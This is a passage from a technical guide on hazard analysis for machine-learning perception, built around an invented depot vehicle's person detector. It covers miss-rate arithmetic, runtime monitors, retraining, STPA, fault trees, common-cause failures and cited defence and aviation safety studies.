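| 5 Would it be hard to find or create enough? | No, software can blank out bands in existing pictures |
| 6 Would the added data represent the corruption adequately? | Not known until someone compares them with pictures from a real loose cable |

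Most of the work described in the answers is avoidable. A simple check could find the blank bands and stop the vehicle, which would change the first answer to no. Nagy and Sivapragasam mention filtering out bad data in a separate list of good practices, but not in the six questions. An analyst should ask about filtering first and consider more training only for corruption that a simple check cannot catch.

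The study calls the arrangement of data sources a training-data modality, and defines three. In modality 1, the attributes come from several sources, each supplying one or more. In modality 2, a single source supplies them all. Modality 3 combines the two. The depot detector uses modality 2, because one camera supplies all its data. If the developers also gave the model readings from a light meter and a wheel-speed sensor, it would use modality 3. Every training picture would then need a light and a speed reading from the same moment, and the analysts would have two more interfaces to examine.

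In all three modalities, the training input has to replicate the input the algorithm will receive in use. This matters more than which modality the training input belongs to. For example, pictures from a hand-held camera would still be modality 2, but the camera's height and movement would be wrong for the vehicle.

The study's worked case is a Naïve Bayes classifier in the robots' mission planner. It uses 17 attributes to choose among five classes of "meta-model", the statistical tables from which the planner works out a route. A classifier of this type calculates a score for each class and picks the highest:

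score = P(class) × P(attribute 1 | class) × … × P(attribute 17 | class)

Here P(class) is how common the class is, and each of the other terms is how often the observed value occurs in that class. If a sensor sends nothing, the classifier can leave out that term and use the other 16. A corrupted value can do more damage, because if it never occurred with the correct class in training, its term is zero and so is that class's whole score, however well the other attributes fit. Developers avoid this by adding a small constant, alpha, to the counts, and the study lists the size of alpha as a point to check. The formula also assumes that the attributes are independent within each class, so one faulty sensor that feeds two attributes counts as two pieces of evidence.

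Nagy and Sivapragasam chose a simple algorithm to keep attention on the recommendations, and say that their analysis does not depend on the choice. The questions in their analysis do apply to other algorithms, but the answers depend on the algorithm. Unlike theirs, the depot detector has no term to leave out when half a picture is missing.

The recommendations remained untested. Because the system was unfinished, the team could not show how often the planner would choose wrongly on corrupted input. The team also did not compare the six questions with an ordinary SSHA to see whether they reveal more hazards.

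### From missed frames to missed people

Developers usually score a detector frame by frame, while the depot's requirement counts encounters. Suppose the detector misses a person in 20 per cent of frames, and the vehicle can stop in time if the detector finds the person in at least one of five frames. If the frames fail independently, the chance of missing the person in all five is:

0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032

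The requirement allows 0.001, so a detector with a poor frame score would pass comfortably.

In another hypothetical case, all five frames fail together in 0.5 per cent of encounters, perhaps because the person's overalls match the trailer behind. The miss rate is then at least 0.005, five times the allowance, however well the detector does in the other encounters. The frame score can be 20 per cent in both cases, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

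| How the five frames fail | Frames missed | Encounters missed | Misses in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 0.032% | About 3 |
| Together in 0.5% of encounters, otherwise independently | 20% | 0.53% | About 53 |
| Always together | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |

If the rest of the frames were independent, shared failures would be tolerable in only about 7 of 10,000 encounters. At 30 frames a second, five consecutive frames take a sixth of a second. Spreading them over a full second would make them less alike but leave less distance for stopping.

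Whether misses can be treated as independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) describes a template for arguing that the perception software in a self-driving car is safe. The template links errors in single frames to hazardous sequences separately for each condition. In the paper's example, a car waiting to turn left misjudges the speed of an oncoming car after several position errors. The template treats errors caused by rain as independent, but not errors caused by the other car's reflective surface, which is still there in the next frame. At the depot, independence seems doubtful even for rain, since a drop on the lens may stay there for a whole encounter.

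A pedestrian's clothing also stays the same for a whole encounter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested pedestrian braking systems in three cars, which Automotive Dive lists as 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), clothes that help drivers notice pedestrians may make them invisible to some of these systems. The study's author, David Kidd, said in Safety + Health Magazine that the moving reflective strips had probably confused the sensors. The tests covered whole braking systems, so they don't show which component failed, but they give the depot team a reason to test reflective jackets as well as the dark coats it worried about during the PHA.

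The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the total number missed. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the duration of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

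The rule for combining detections across frames also affects the result. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses an example with a stopped car ahead, in which tracking software keeps track of a detected car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent between frames and the miss rate were 20 per cent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 1.6 in 10 billion, but nobody should rely on this figure without evidence of independence. Tracking also doesn't help with a person the detector has never found, because there is no earlier detection to use.

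A small change to the depot's rule could undo the safety case without touching the model. Suppose staff complain about false stops, and a programmer makes the vehicle wait for two detections in five frames instead of one. Even with independent frames, the miss rate becomes:

0.2<sup>5</sup> + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.00672

This is nearly seven times the allowance. The second term covers the encounters in which the detector finds the person exactly once.

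The depot team should therefore run each recorded encounter through the whole subsystem and check whether the right message would reach the brakes in time. The figure of 2,995 encounters per condition applies to this test. Frame scores are still useful for finding the cause of a miss and for checking whether frames fail independently. In 3,000 encounters with a 20 per cent frame miss rate, independent frames would produce about one complete miss, so fifteen would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

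The depot should not use the error margin from *The missing link*, *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *m* is the measured rate, *N* is the number of samples, and *z* sets the confidence level. If a test has no misses, *m* and the margin are both zero, which would wrongly imply that the detector never misses. The calculation in the RHA avoids this problem.

### Checking the input

An input check can be a few lines of ordinary code that reject, for example, a picture of the wrong size, one with an old time stamp or an exact copy of the last frame. Engineers can analyse this code line by line. Other checks don't need the picture. A light meter can stop the vehicle when a lamp fails, and a position sensor can keep it in the approved lanes. Where software can't reliably judge the lighting from an image, Adelard suggests installing more lamps and monitoring the light level.

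Some dangerous input passes all these checks, such as a picture that is recent, complete and well lit but unlike anything in the training set. Developers have built monitors, usually called out-of-distribution detectors, to flag such pictures, but recent measurements of their performance are discouraging.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle against the intended approach. The second measured each picture's brightness, saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with those in the training set. The third compared values inside the model with those from its correct detections. The software made an error in about 20 per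 cent of 2,212 computer-generated pictures. The percentages below are derived from the study's results.

| Monitor | Share of errors it rejected | Share of all pictures it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the model | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected 41 per cent of the pictures at random would catch about 41 per cent of the errors, so catching 48 per cent is a modest gain. Only the monitor of values inside the model did clearly better than chance by itself. The comparison is a little harsh on the monitors, since checking the operating conditions is worthwhile even when the software is right, and the study counted a loosely fitting box as an error. But a depot vehicle that rejected two frames in five would hardly move, and Dario and colleagues also conclude that the monitors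 make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The monitor of unfamiliar pictures did better when the researchers damaged the pictures, but it was still unreliable. It rejected every picture with medium or heavy defocus blur. It also rejected nearly every picture with the lightest random noise, including the two-thirds that the software handled correctly. With medium blur like that from frosted glass, it caught fewer than one error in six. A scratched lens cover at the depot might produce a similar blur.

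The evidence on detecting people is closer to the depot's problem. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used a standard detector that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They let several monitors reject pictures and measured the share of people found in those that remained. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar input raised that share only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. A detector often misses people in ordinary pictures, for instance because they are small or half hidden, and those pictures contain nothing unfamiliar for such a monitor to detect.

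Their own monitor did much better, raising the share to 84.5 per cent, because they trained it on examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's internal values with a large general-purpose vision model's description of the same picture, and warns when the two disagree. The gain was smaller when the pictures changed. The share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent for pictures of bad weather, and from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent on average across six unusual sets, most of them artwork. The paper's conclusion claims about 85 per cent for unfamiliar pictures too, but its own results contradict this.

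Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor to reject 5 per cent of the ordinary pictures that the detector handled correctly. At 30 frames a second, that would average one or two false alarms a second. The depot could make the vehicle wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then have to find out how the monitor's errors cluster, as it did for the detector. Running a second large model also takes time, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the delay for future work.

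These results support Adelard's advice not to rely heavily on monitors for unfamiliar input, and to explore in the hazard analysis what happens when they fail. The depot team should calculate the miss rate as if such a monitor were absent. It can still use the monitor to save unusual pictures for the developers, who may find in them a condition that nobody had listed.

### Bounding what the detector can do

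A bounding function limits the model's output or the action that follows from it. At the depot, ordinary code could reject the output and apply the brakes if a distance is negative or a person appears to move ten metres between frames. This check catches impossible reports but cannot catch the most dangerous one, a false "nobody in the path", because that is a valid message.

The function therefore has to limit what the vehicle may do after a clear report. It could stop the vehicle unless another clear report arrives within a fraction of a second, and hold it to walking pace in lanes where the detector hasn't passed its tests. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more frames to find the person. It also slows deliveries, which the company can weigh against the price of more pictures.

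Critical functions may require this kind of design. According to the U.S. Air Force's airworthiness advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), learned functions typically don't meet all the usual criteria for verifying software, so programmes may have to develop specific architectures and agree on tailored criteria. The Air Force recommends consulting its airworthiness specialists early. A programme that waits for the SSHA may find that the vehicle has no room for another sensor or no computing time for the checks.

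### What to reopen after retraining

Retraining a model requires much wider checks than correcting ordinary code. Adelard warns that changing the data, the model or the training process can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, and that even the order of the training data can matter. It expects any such change to require complete revalidation of the trained model.

All entries that rely on the old model's results no longer have supporting evidence. The team doesn't have to repeat the whole safety programme, though, because a collision is still catastrophic and the vehicle still encounters 10,000 people a year.

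| Change | Data requirements to reopen | Hazard entries to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the same pictures | None, once the team confirms that the files are the same | All that cite the old model's results | All six conditions, false reports, position errors and timing |
| New training pictures | Coverage, labels, origin and separation from the test set | The same, starting with the gap the pictures were meant to fill | The same |
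| A new labelling rule | The definition of a person and the limit on position error | The same, starting with missed people and late braking | The same, after correcting the test labels |
| New preprocessing | Resolution, brightness and similarity to the vehicle's pictures | The same, starting with small and distant people | The same, with the interface checks |
| A new threshold or frame rule | None | Missed people and false stops | All encounters, using the saved scores |
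| New lamps, camera or uniforms, with the same model | Similarity of all three data sets to the depot | All that rely on pictures of the old conditions | New encounters filmed under the new conditions |

The last row is easy to miss because nobody has changed the software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, from slow ones, such as the growth of crops around a farm robot. Either may require retraining the model and its monitor and revising the safety case. After retraining, a monitor that compares the model's internal values with stored ones needs attention even if the depot hasn't changed, because the stored values came from the old model.

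The team can work through the table in this order:

1. Record the versions of the data, training program, preprocessing, model, threshold and monitor.
2. Write down the reason for the change and the hazard entry it should improve.
3. Reopen the entries and suspend any claims based on the old results.
4. Run the tests through the whole subsystem.
5. Compare the old and new versions encounter by encounter.
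6. Close each entry separately, citing the new evidence.

The comparison in step 5 shows why a better average is not enough to close an entry. Suppose the old version missed 40 of 10,000 validation encounters and the new version misses 25. Both versions missed the same ten encounters, so retraining fixed 30 misses and created 15. If nine of the new misses involve people partly hidden by freight, the developers may have improved the detector at night but made it worse in a condition where it had already passed. The team has to reopen the entry for that condition, even though total misses fell by more than a third.

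The company can reuse its 17,970 test encounters, unless the developers used failures in them to choose the new training pictures or the new threshold.

The vehicle can keep running the old version until the team has closed the entries, provided the evidence for that version still applies. If the detector was retrained because it missed a person in the lanes, that evidence is already in doubt, and the company should keep the vehicle out of the affected lanes in the meantime.

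## System hazard analysis when models are integrated

A detector that passes all its own tests can still contribute to a collision once the company connects it to a scanner, a set of brakes and the people who run the depot. In the system hazard analysis (SHA), analysts look for hazards that don't show up in any one subsystem, such as a plausible but wrong result that one part passes to the next, or a single cause that defeats two safeguards. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

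### When one model's output feeds another

Suppose the depot company adds the small model that estimates from the camera picture how hard it is raining. A developer notices that the detector finds more people in rain with a lower threshold, and uses the rain model's output to set the threshold.

In rain, the detector misses 0.1 per cent of people with the rain setting but 3 per cent with the dry setting. The rain model chooses the dry setting by mistake in 5 per cent of rainy encounters. The combined miss rate in rain is:

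0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.00245

This is almost two and a half times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The detector still passed its rain test because the tester had set the threshold by hand. The true figure could be even higher, because the pictures that the rain model gets wrong may be dark or blurred, which would also make people harder to find.

The package robots in the Navy study have a longer chain. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe an image recognition network that passes its result to a second network, which controls the robot's movements. When the first network recognises the recipient, the second slows the robot, unfastens the package and holds it out. If the first network identifies the wrong person, the second will still carry out the handover without error, so an analyst who studied only the second network would find no fault.

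### The switch from satellite navigation to image recognition

When the robots switch from GPS waypoints to image recognition, control passes from ordinary software to a trained network. A separate function makes the switch at a set distance from the recipient. The network then steers by direction and distance and also takes over obstacle avoidance.

The switch could be dangerous even if each part met its own specification. Suppose the developers trained the network on people 5 to 30 metres away, while another team set the switch at 50 metres. The network would then start processing figures smaller than any in its training set, in a street where several people resemble the recipient. A GPS error could cause the same problem by triggering the switch early. If the error triggers the switch late, the robot may already have walked past the recipient.

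The data requirements should therefore specify the switching distance. The training and test sets need to include people seen at that distance, with an allowance for GPS error, and from the height of a walking robot. If someone later changes the switching distance to save time, the team has to revisit those requirements even though the network is unchanged.

The transfer from the ordinary software to the network needs its own analysis. A cyclist might cross the robot's path after the ordinary software stops avoiding obstacles but before the network has processed its first picture. Under the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a system should generally be in a verifiably safe state before it changes mode, and designers should make sure that delays during the change do not affect safety. For the robot, that could mean standing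 still until the network has identified one candidate.

The guide also describes a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or ordinary software reviews what the autonomous function plans to do and can intervene. At the switch, the checkpoint could compare the candidate's position with the expected meeting place and keep the package locked if the two are far apart. This check doesn't use the network's judgement of who the person is, so it could catch some mistakes that the network would repeat if it checked the same picture again. It wouldn't help if the wrong person were standing at the meeting place.

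### Operators who trust or ignore the output

At the depot, a supervisor watches the vehicle on a screen and can restart it after a stop. It stops for no visible reason about once every two hours, or 2,500 times a year. In five of those stops, someone is crouching out of the supervisor's view. A supervisor who has pressed "restart" hundreds of times without harm has little reason to expect harm the next time.

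The people in the lanes may make the opposite mistake and start stepping out in front of the vehicle if it has always stopped for them. This raises the number of encounters, and fewer of the people the detector misses will be ready to jump clear. The safety calculations' figure of 10,000 encounters a year is then too low, even though the detector hasn't changed.

A model's mistake can also influence the person who is supposed to catch it. In the hands-off driving example from the functional hazard analysis (FHA), the assessment relies on the driver to refuse when the car mistakenly offers to steer itself. But Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs. A driver could reasonably take the offer as evidence that the road is suitable, and would then not be checking the car's decision independently.

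The Department of Defense's guide says that an unmanned system should never override human control, partly because an operator may know more about the situation than the machine does. The depot supervisor often knows less, so although a stop command should always take effect, a restart command should not override a detector or scanner that reports a person. The guide supports this distinction elsewhere by saying that a system should reject commands that are not valid for its current state.

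Remote driving creates another handover when the supervisor steers the vehicle out of a blocked lane and returns it to automatic control. The supervisor and the automatic system may each briefly rely on the other to monitor the path. The vehicle should stay still until the detector and scanner have both signalled that they are working and the supervisor has released control.

### Four steps of system-theoretic process analysis

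System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding hazards like these. It treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can cover cases where every component works as designed. Mutuel divides STPA into four steps in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a set of slides from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command.

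The Army analysts derive the losses by listing the stakeholders and asking what each one values. The depot's list includes warehouse staff, lorry drivers, visitors and the attendants who hose down lorries in a wash bay beside one of the lanes. The worst loss is a death, and the hazard that leads to it is a vehicle moving towards a person without enough room to stop. This hazard is broader than the one in the requirements hazard analysis (RHA) because it includes cases in which the brakes receive a signal but can't stop the vehicle in time.

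**Model the control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls each process, and what information comes back.

| Controller | Process it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The vehicle, through its controller | Start, stop, restart, drive remotely | Video, speed, reason for the last stop |
| Vehicle controller | Motor and brakes | Move, brake, release brakes | Reports from the detector and scanner, wheel speed |
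| Wash-bay attendant | Wash pump | On, off | A view of the lorry |

The drawing has no connection between the wash pump and the vehicle. The supervisor can't tell whether the pump is running, and the vehicle may drive through the spray.

**Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts turn each example into a constraint on the controller.

| Way of being unsafe | Example at the depot | Constraint |
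|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | It does not brake when a person is ahead | It must brake for any person in the path |
| It gives the command in the wrong situation | The supervisor restarts the vehicle with a person in front of it | A restart must have no effect until both sensors report a clear lane |
| It gives the command too early, too late or out of order | It brakes when the vehicle is already too close to stop | It must brake while there is still room to stop |
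| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes because a crouching person disappears from a few frames | It must hold the brakes until it has confirmed that the person has left |

**Find the loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why each unsafe action could occur. They take the last row of the table and place it beside the wash bay:

1. The controller releases the brakes because both sensors report a clear lane.
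2. The scanner reports a clear lane because the spray scatters its light.
3. The detector reports a clear lane because the spray blurs the person's outline.
4. The developers never trained or tested the detector on pictures of spray.
5. The list of conditions had no entry for spray, because the team thought about weather and lighting and did not ask the attendants.

The last two steps show that the training and test sets must include images of people in and behind the spray, taken from the height of the vehicle's camera, by day and by night. The metadata must record whether the pump was running, since nobody can reliably distinguish spray from rain in every picture.

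The analysts also have to ask why a correct command might not work. Water and detergent run from the wash bay into the lane, so the vehicle may slide after the controller has commanded full braking. The RHA included a stopping-distance calculation for a wet floor, but probably not for a soapy one. The company would need a drain, a lower speed or a different route, because more pictures would not solve this problem.

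### Fault trees and the Army's experience

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes. At the depot, the top event is "no signal reaches the brakes although a person is in the path". An AND gate sits below it, because the detector and scanner must both miss the person. If the failures are independent, the tree gives the same rate as the RHA, 1 in 1,000,000.

A fault tree can include the spray as a separate branch with its own probability, but only if someone has thought of it. In STPA, the team examines people, commands and missing feedback, which makes them more likely to think of the spray, although they could still overlook it if they left out the wash-bay attendants. STPA does not produce probabilities, so the depot team should use it to find the scenarios and then use a fault tree to calculate the probabilities of the most important ones.

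Mutuel presents STPA as a supplement to existing analyses, particularly for hazards that arise without a component failure or result from training, doctrine or interactions between systems. Army analysts applied it to future vertical lift, a programme for new aircraft and the systems that work with them. They found missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several disciplines. The slides don't give the number of missing interfaces or indicate whether another method would also have found them. Mutuel calls analyses of this kind "an avenue but not a complete solution" for AI systems whose use is uncertain.

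The method also depends heavily on who takes part. The Army's lessons include having a trained facilitator and representatives of the people who operate, maintain, engineer and teach the system. Abbaspour and colleagues list both STPA and fault trees among the methods for analysing AI, but do not compare their results.

### What the spray does to the calculation

The depot team now measures both devices near the wash bay. Spray is present in 2 per cent of encounters. In the spray, the detector misses 2 per cent of people and the scanner misses 5 per cent. Elsewhere, the detector misses 0.06 per cent and the scanner misses nobody. Their average miss rates are:

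Detector: 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0006 = 0.000988

Scanner: 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.001

Both averages meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying them gives slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000, so the system appears to meet its requirement. But the scanner's misses all occur in the spray, where the detector is also at its worst. Even if the two devices fail independently within the spray, the rate at which both miss is:

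0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00002

This is 2 in 100,000 encounters, or 20 times the target. The table gives the average numbers for a year.

| Place | Encounters | Detector misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the spray | 200 | 4 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Elsewhere | 9,800 | 5.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole depot | 10,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.2 |

The company can expect one uncaught miss every five years instead of one every 100. The same spray makes both devices more likely to fail, so their failures are linked even though neither device affects the other and they use different physical principles.

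The team should also check whether the two devices fail independently in the spray, since the thickest part of the plume may cause both to miss a person. If they do fail independently, 1,000 staged encounters would produce about one joint miss. Ten joint misses would raise the expected number of joint misses at the depot to two a year. In the worst case, the scanner would miss everyone the detector misses, and there would be four a year.

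The detector passed all six tests because none of them included spray. Testing the whole system directly would be impractical, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 1,000,000 would take about three million encounters without a joint miss, or 300 years of normal operation. The team would do better to look for patterns in each device's misses. Ten scanner misses in one lane should make an analyst suspicious even if the detector caught the person each time.

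### Back to the FHA and the data

The result undermines the claim that the detector belongs in software control category (SCC) 3. That claim depended on a scanner that worked in every dangerous condition on the team's list and did not fail for the same reasons as the detector. Now that the team knows about the spray, it has to add it to the list. Defending the claim on the grounds that the scanner works in every condition already listed would reward the team for leaving spray out.

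The detector therefore returns to SCC 2 at best. Its software criticality index returns to 1, which again requires the code analysis the company had hoped to avoid.

The company could make spray a seventh test condition. Staging the test encounters would cost another $179,700, as it did for people crouching at night, and the developers would also need training pictures. If the detector then missed only 1 in 1,000 people in the spray, the joint miss rate would be:

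0.02 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000001

This meets the target exactly, with no margin for failures that cluster in the thickest spray. The new pictures would make the detector safer but would not restore the independent safeguard. The scanner would still miss one person in 20 beside the wash bay, so a reviewer could still refuse SCC 3.

An interlock may be a better choice. It would keep the vehicle out of the lane until the pump has stopped and the spray has cleared. Engineers could analyse this simple control line by line, and the company might not need the expensive pictures. The team would have to grade the interlock as safety-critical and check what happens if someone starts the pump when the vehicle is already in the lane. Moving the wash bay would remove the problem.

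### Models that learned from the same pictures

Suppose the company instead adds a second learned detector. If neither detector's training pictures included spray, both may fail in it, even if the second has a different design and runs on a separate processor.

In the worst case, the second detector misses the same people as the first and adds no protection. Developers can measure how often both miss the same person on the validation set. If each detector misses 50 of 10,000 people and the failures are independent, a joint miss would occur about once in four such sets. Twenty joint misses in one set would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The team should then look at those pictures, because the cause could be the training data, the labels or a person whom no camera could see.

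The Department of Defense's guide tells designers to minimise common-cause failures. Its examples include using redundant position sensors and storing critical data in more than one area of memory. These measures help against hardware faults and corrupted data, but two intact copies of the same model will make the same mistake on the same picture. The Navy's two robots are identical, so a gap in the synthetic training images could lead both to choose the same wrong person.

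### Three cameras on a runway

Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE companies wrote *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) for the Federal Aviation Administration. The report examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects unsuitable pictures, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

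The data came from a flight simulator, with one runway and one camera on the right wing. Another team had already reduced each picture to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values and trained five small networks on these grids. They trained four of the networks on a single condition each, and the fifth on all 179,327 training pictures. The table gives each network's error score on test pictures, where lower is better. The score combines errors in position and direction, so it is not a distance.

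| Training pictures | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The three networks trained only on daytime pictures all perform poorly at night, so an aircraft carrying all three would have three different networks with the same weakness. The study does not discuss shared training data as a common cause of failure or count how often several networks fail on the same picture, but its scores show how networks could fail together for this reason.

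Training on all four conditions helps a great deal, but the error at night is still four to six times the error in the other conditions. Adding a missing condition to the training set may therefore not be enough. The tiny pictures might contain too little information at night, in which case more of them would not help. The data also cover only one of the three camera positions, so they don't show how well a network would work with the nose or left-wing camera.

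The hazard assessment identifies failure conditions at three levels:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering; incorrect steering |
| The perception units together | No position data from any unit; dangerously misleading data from the combined set |
| Neural network | Wrong output because of noise or distortion missing from the training data; no output because the filter rejects unfamiliar input |

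Paul and colleagues treat the system's failures as potentially catastrophic and assign it design assurance level (DAL) A, the most demanding in civil aviation. They also point out that, at the third level, a network can receive a valid picture, work as its developers expect and still give a wrong answer, because nobody expects it to be right every time. They count such an answer as a failure condition if it can contribute to a hazard higher up. The same reasoning applies to the depot detector in the spray, where no part has broken.

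The assessment leads to two requirements. First, the training data must include artificially altered pictures that cover all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. This requirement links a system hazard to the data, but an engineer can check it only against a list of variations, and the depot's list did not include spray.

The second requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues put this safeguard outside the perception unit because a single unit cannot detect that its answer to an unfamiliar picture is wrong. This is a sensible precaution against separate errors, but if a gap in shared training data makes all three networks report the same wrong position, there is no alarm. Even two matching wrong answers could prevent the alarm, since the requirement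 applies only when all three disagree. An independent check would need a different source of information, such as a radio signal from the runway.

The report mainly offers safety arguments and does not demonstrate that the system is safe. These arguments concern whether the requirements capture what people want, whether the software meets them, and whether anything else in the software could cause unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues leave open how to measure a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in use. Without a failure probability for each network and a measure of how often the networks fail together, nobody can calculate how much safety the second and third cameras add.

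### Choosing integration tests from the hazards

If the depot team combined seven conditions with six interface faults and four kinds of unsafe command, it would have 168 test cases before considering speed or load. The team can use the SHA to choose which of these to run. It should start with scenarios that could kill someone and, among those, give priority to the ones in which one cause affects several safeguards or the parts have never worked together.

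| Scenario from the SHA | Integration test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Spray affects the detector, scanner and brakes | A dummy crouches beside the running wash while a fully loaded vehicle approaches | The vehicle stops in time, and the team records what each sensor reported |
| The rain model chooses the wrong threshold | A tester forces the dry setting during rain | The vehicle stops for the dummy or rejects the setting |
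| The controller releases the brakes too soon | A dummy drops from standing to crouching behind a pallet | The vehicle stays still until the dummy has gone |
| A restart command arrives late | A tester delays the command and moves a dummy into the lane | The vehicle discards the old command |
| Control is unclear after remote driving | The radio link fails just as the supervisor returns control | The vehicle stops and waits |

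The record in the first row matters because the scanner alone might make the vehicle stop. The test would then pass while hiding a detector failure that becomes dangerous on another day. The team should also repeat the test with each sensor disabled in turn. The dummy has to resemble a person to both sensors, so it needs realistic clothing for the camera and a surface that reflects the scanner's light much as a person would.

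These tests check whether the safeguards work together in the situations most likely to make them fail. A few dozen successful stops can't establish a failure rate of one in a million, so the team still needs the miss rates from each condition and the evidence about shared causes.

The Department of Defense's guide calls for end-to-end tests when a system contains reused parts, and cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its first flight, in June 1996, ended after about 40 seconds. A software module reused from Ariane 4, needed only before launch, failed when converting a number to a format too small to hold it, which caused the rocket to steer violently and break up. A detector reused from another vehicle needs the same end-to-end tests, even if it has years of good results, because the new vehicle's camera, brakes or restart procedure may violate an assumption that nobody wrote down.

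### What operating and support analysis adds

In a 2023 slide, Green assigns test data, simulators and training to the operating and support hazard analysis. At the depot, all three affect what people expect the vehicle to do.

The Department of Defense's guide says that training given after testing should cover a system's limitations as well as its capabilities. The depot should therefore use its test results to teach supervisors where the detector missed people, with recordings of those misses, as well as telling them that it found 99.9 per cent of people. Supervisors also need practice with the five stops a year in which a person is present but hard to see.

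Staff can learn the wrong lesson from a training simulator. If the simulated vehicle always stops, they will learn to trust it too much. If every exercise contains a hidden person, they may expect one at every stop in training but go back to pressing "restart" on an ordinary shift. The simulator needs harmless and dangerous stops, with long uneventful periods between them. It must also be clearly separate from the real vehicle, so that a practice command can't start the motor.

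Simulators that produce evidence for a safety decision have to meet a higher standard. The guide says that models, simulations and other test tools must be verified, validated and accredited if they support an acquisition decision. For the wash bay, the team would compare simulated spray with recordings from the real camera and scanner, because simulated spray that looks convincing on a screen may still have the wrong effect on laser light.

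When training and test pictures come from one simulator, as in the runway study, both sets may also be missing the same kind of spray. The depot should keep some real encounters for the final test, and the people who build the training simulator should not use those encounters.

The analysis also identifies maintenance tasks that affect the data. Someone has to clean detergent from the lens, check the pump interlock and tell the safety team if the wash bay changes its cleaning product or opening hours. Longer hours would put spray in more than 2 per cent of encounters, and the joint miss rate would then be out of date. A sign telling people not to crouch near the wash bay may help a little, but it comes last in the order of controls and does not restore the detector's SCC 3 rating.
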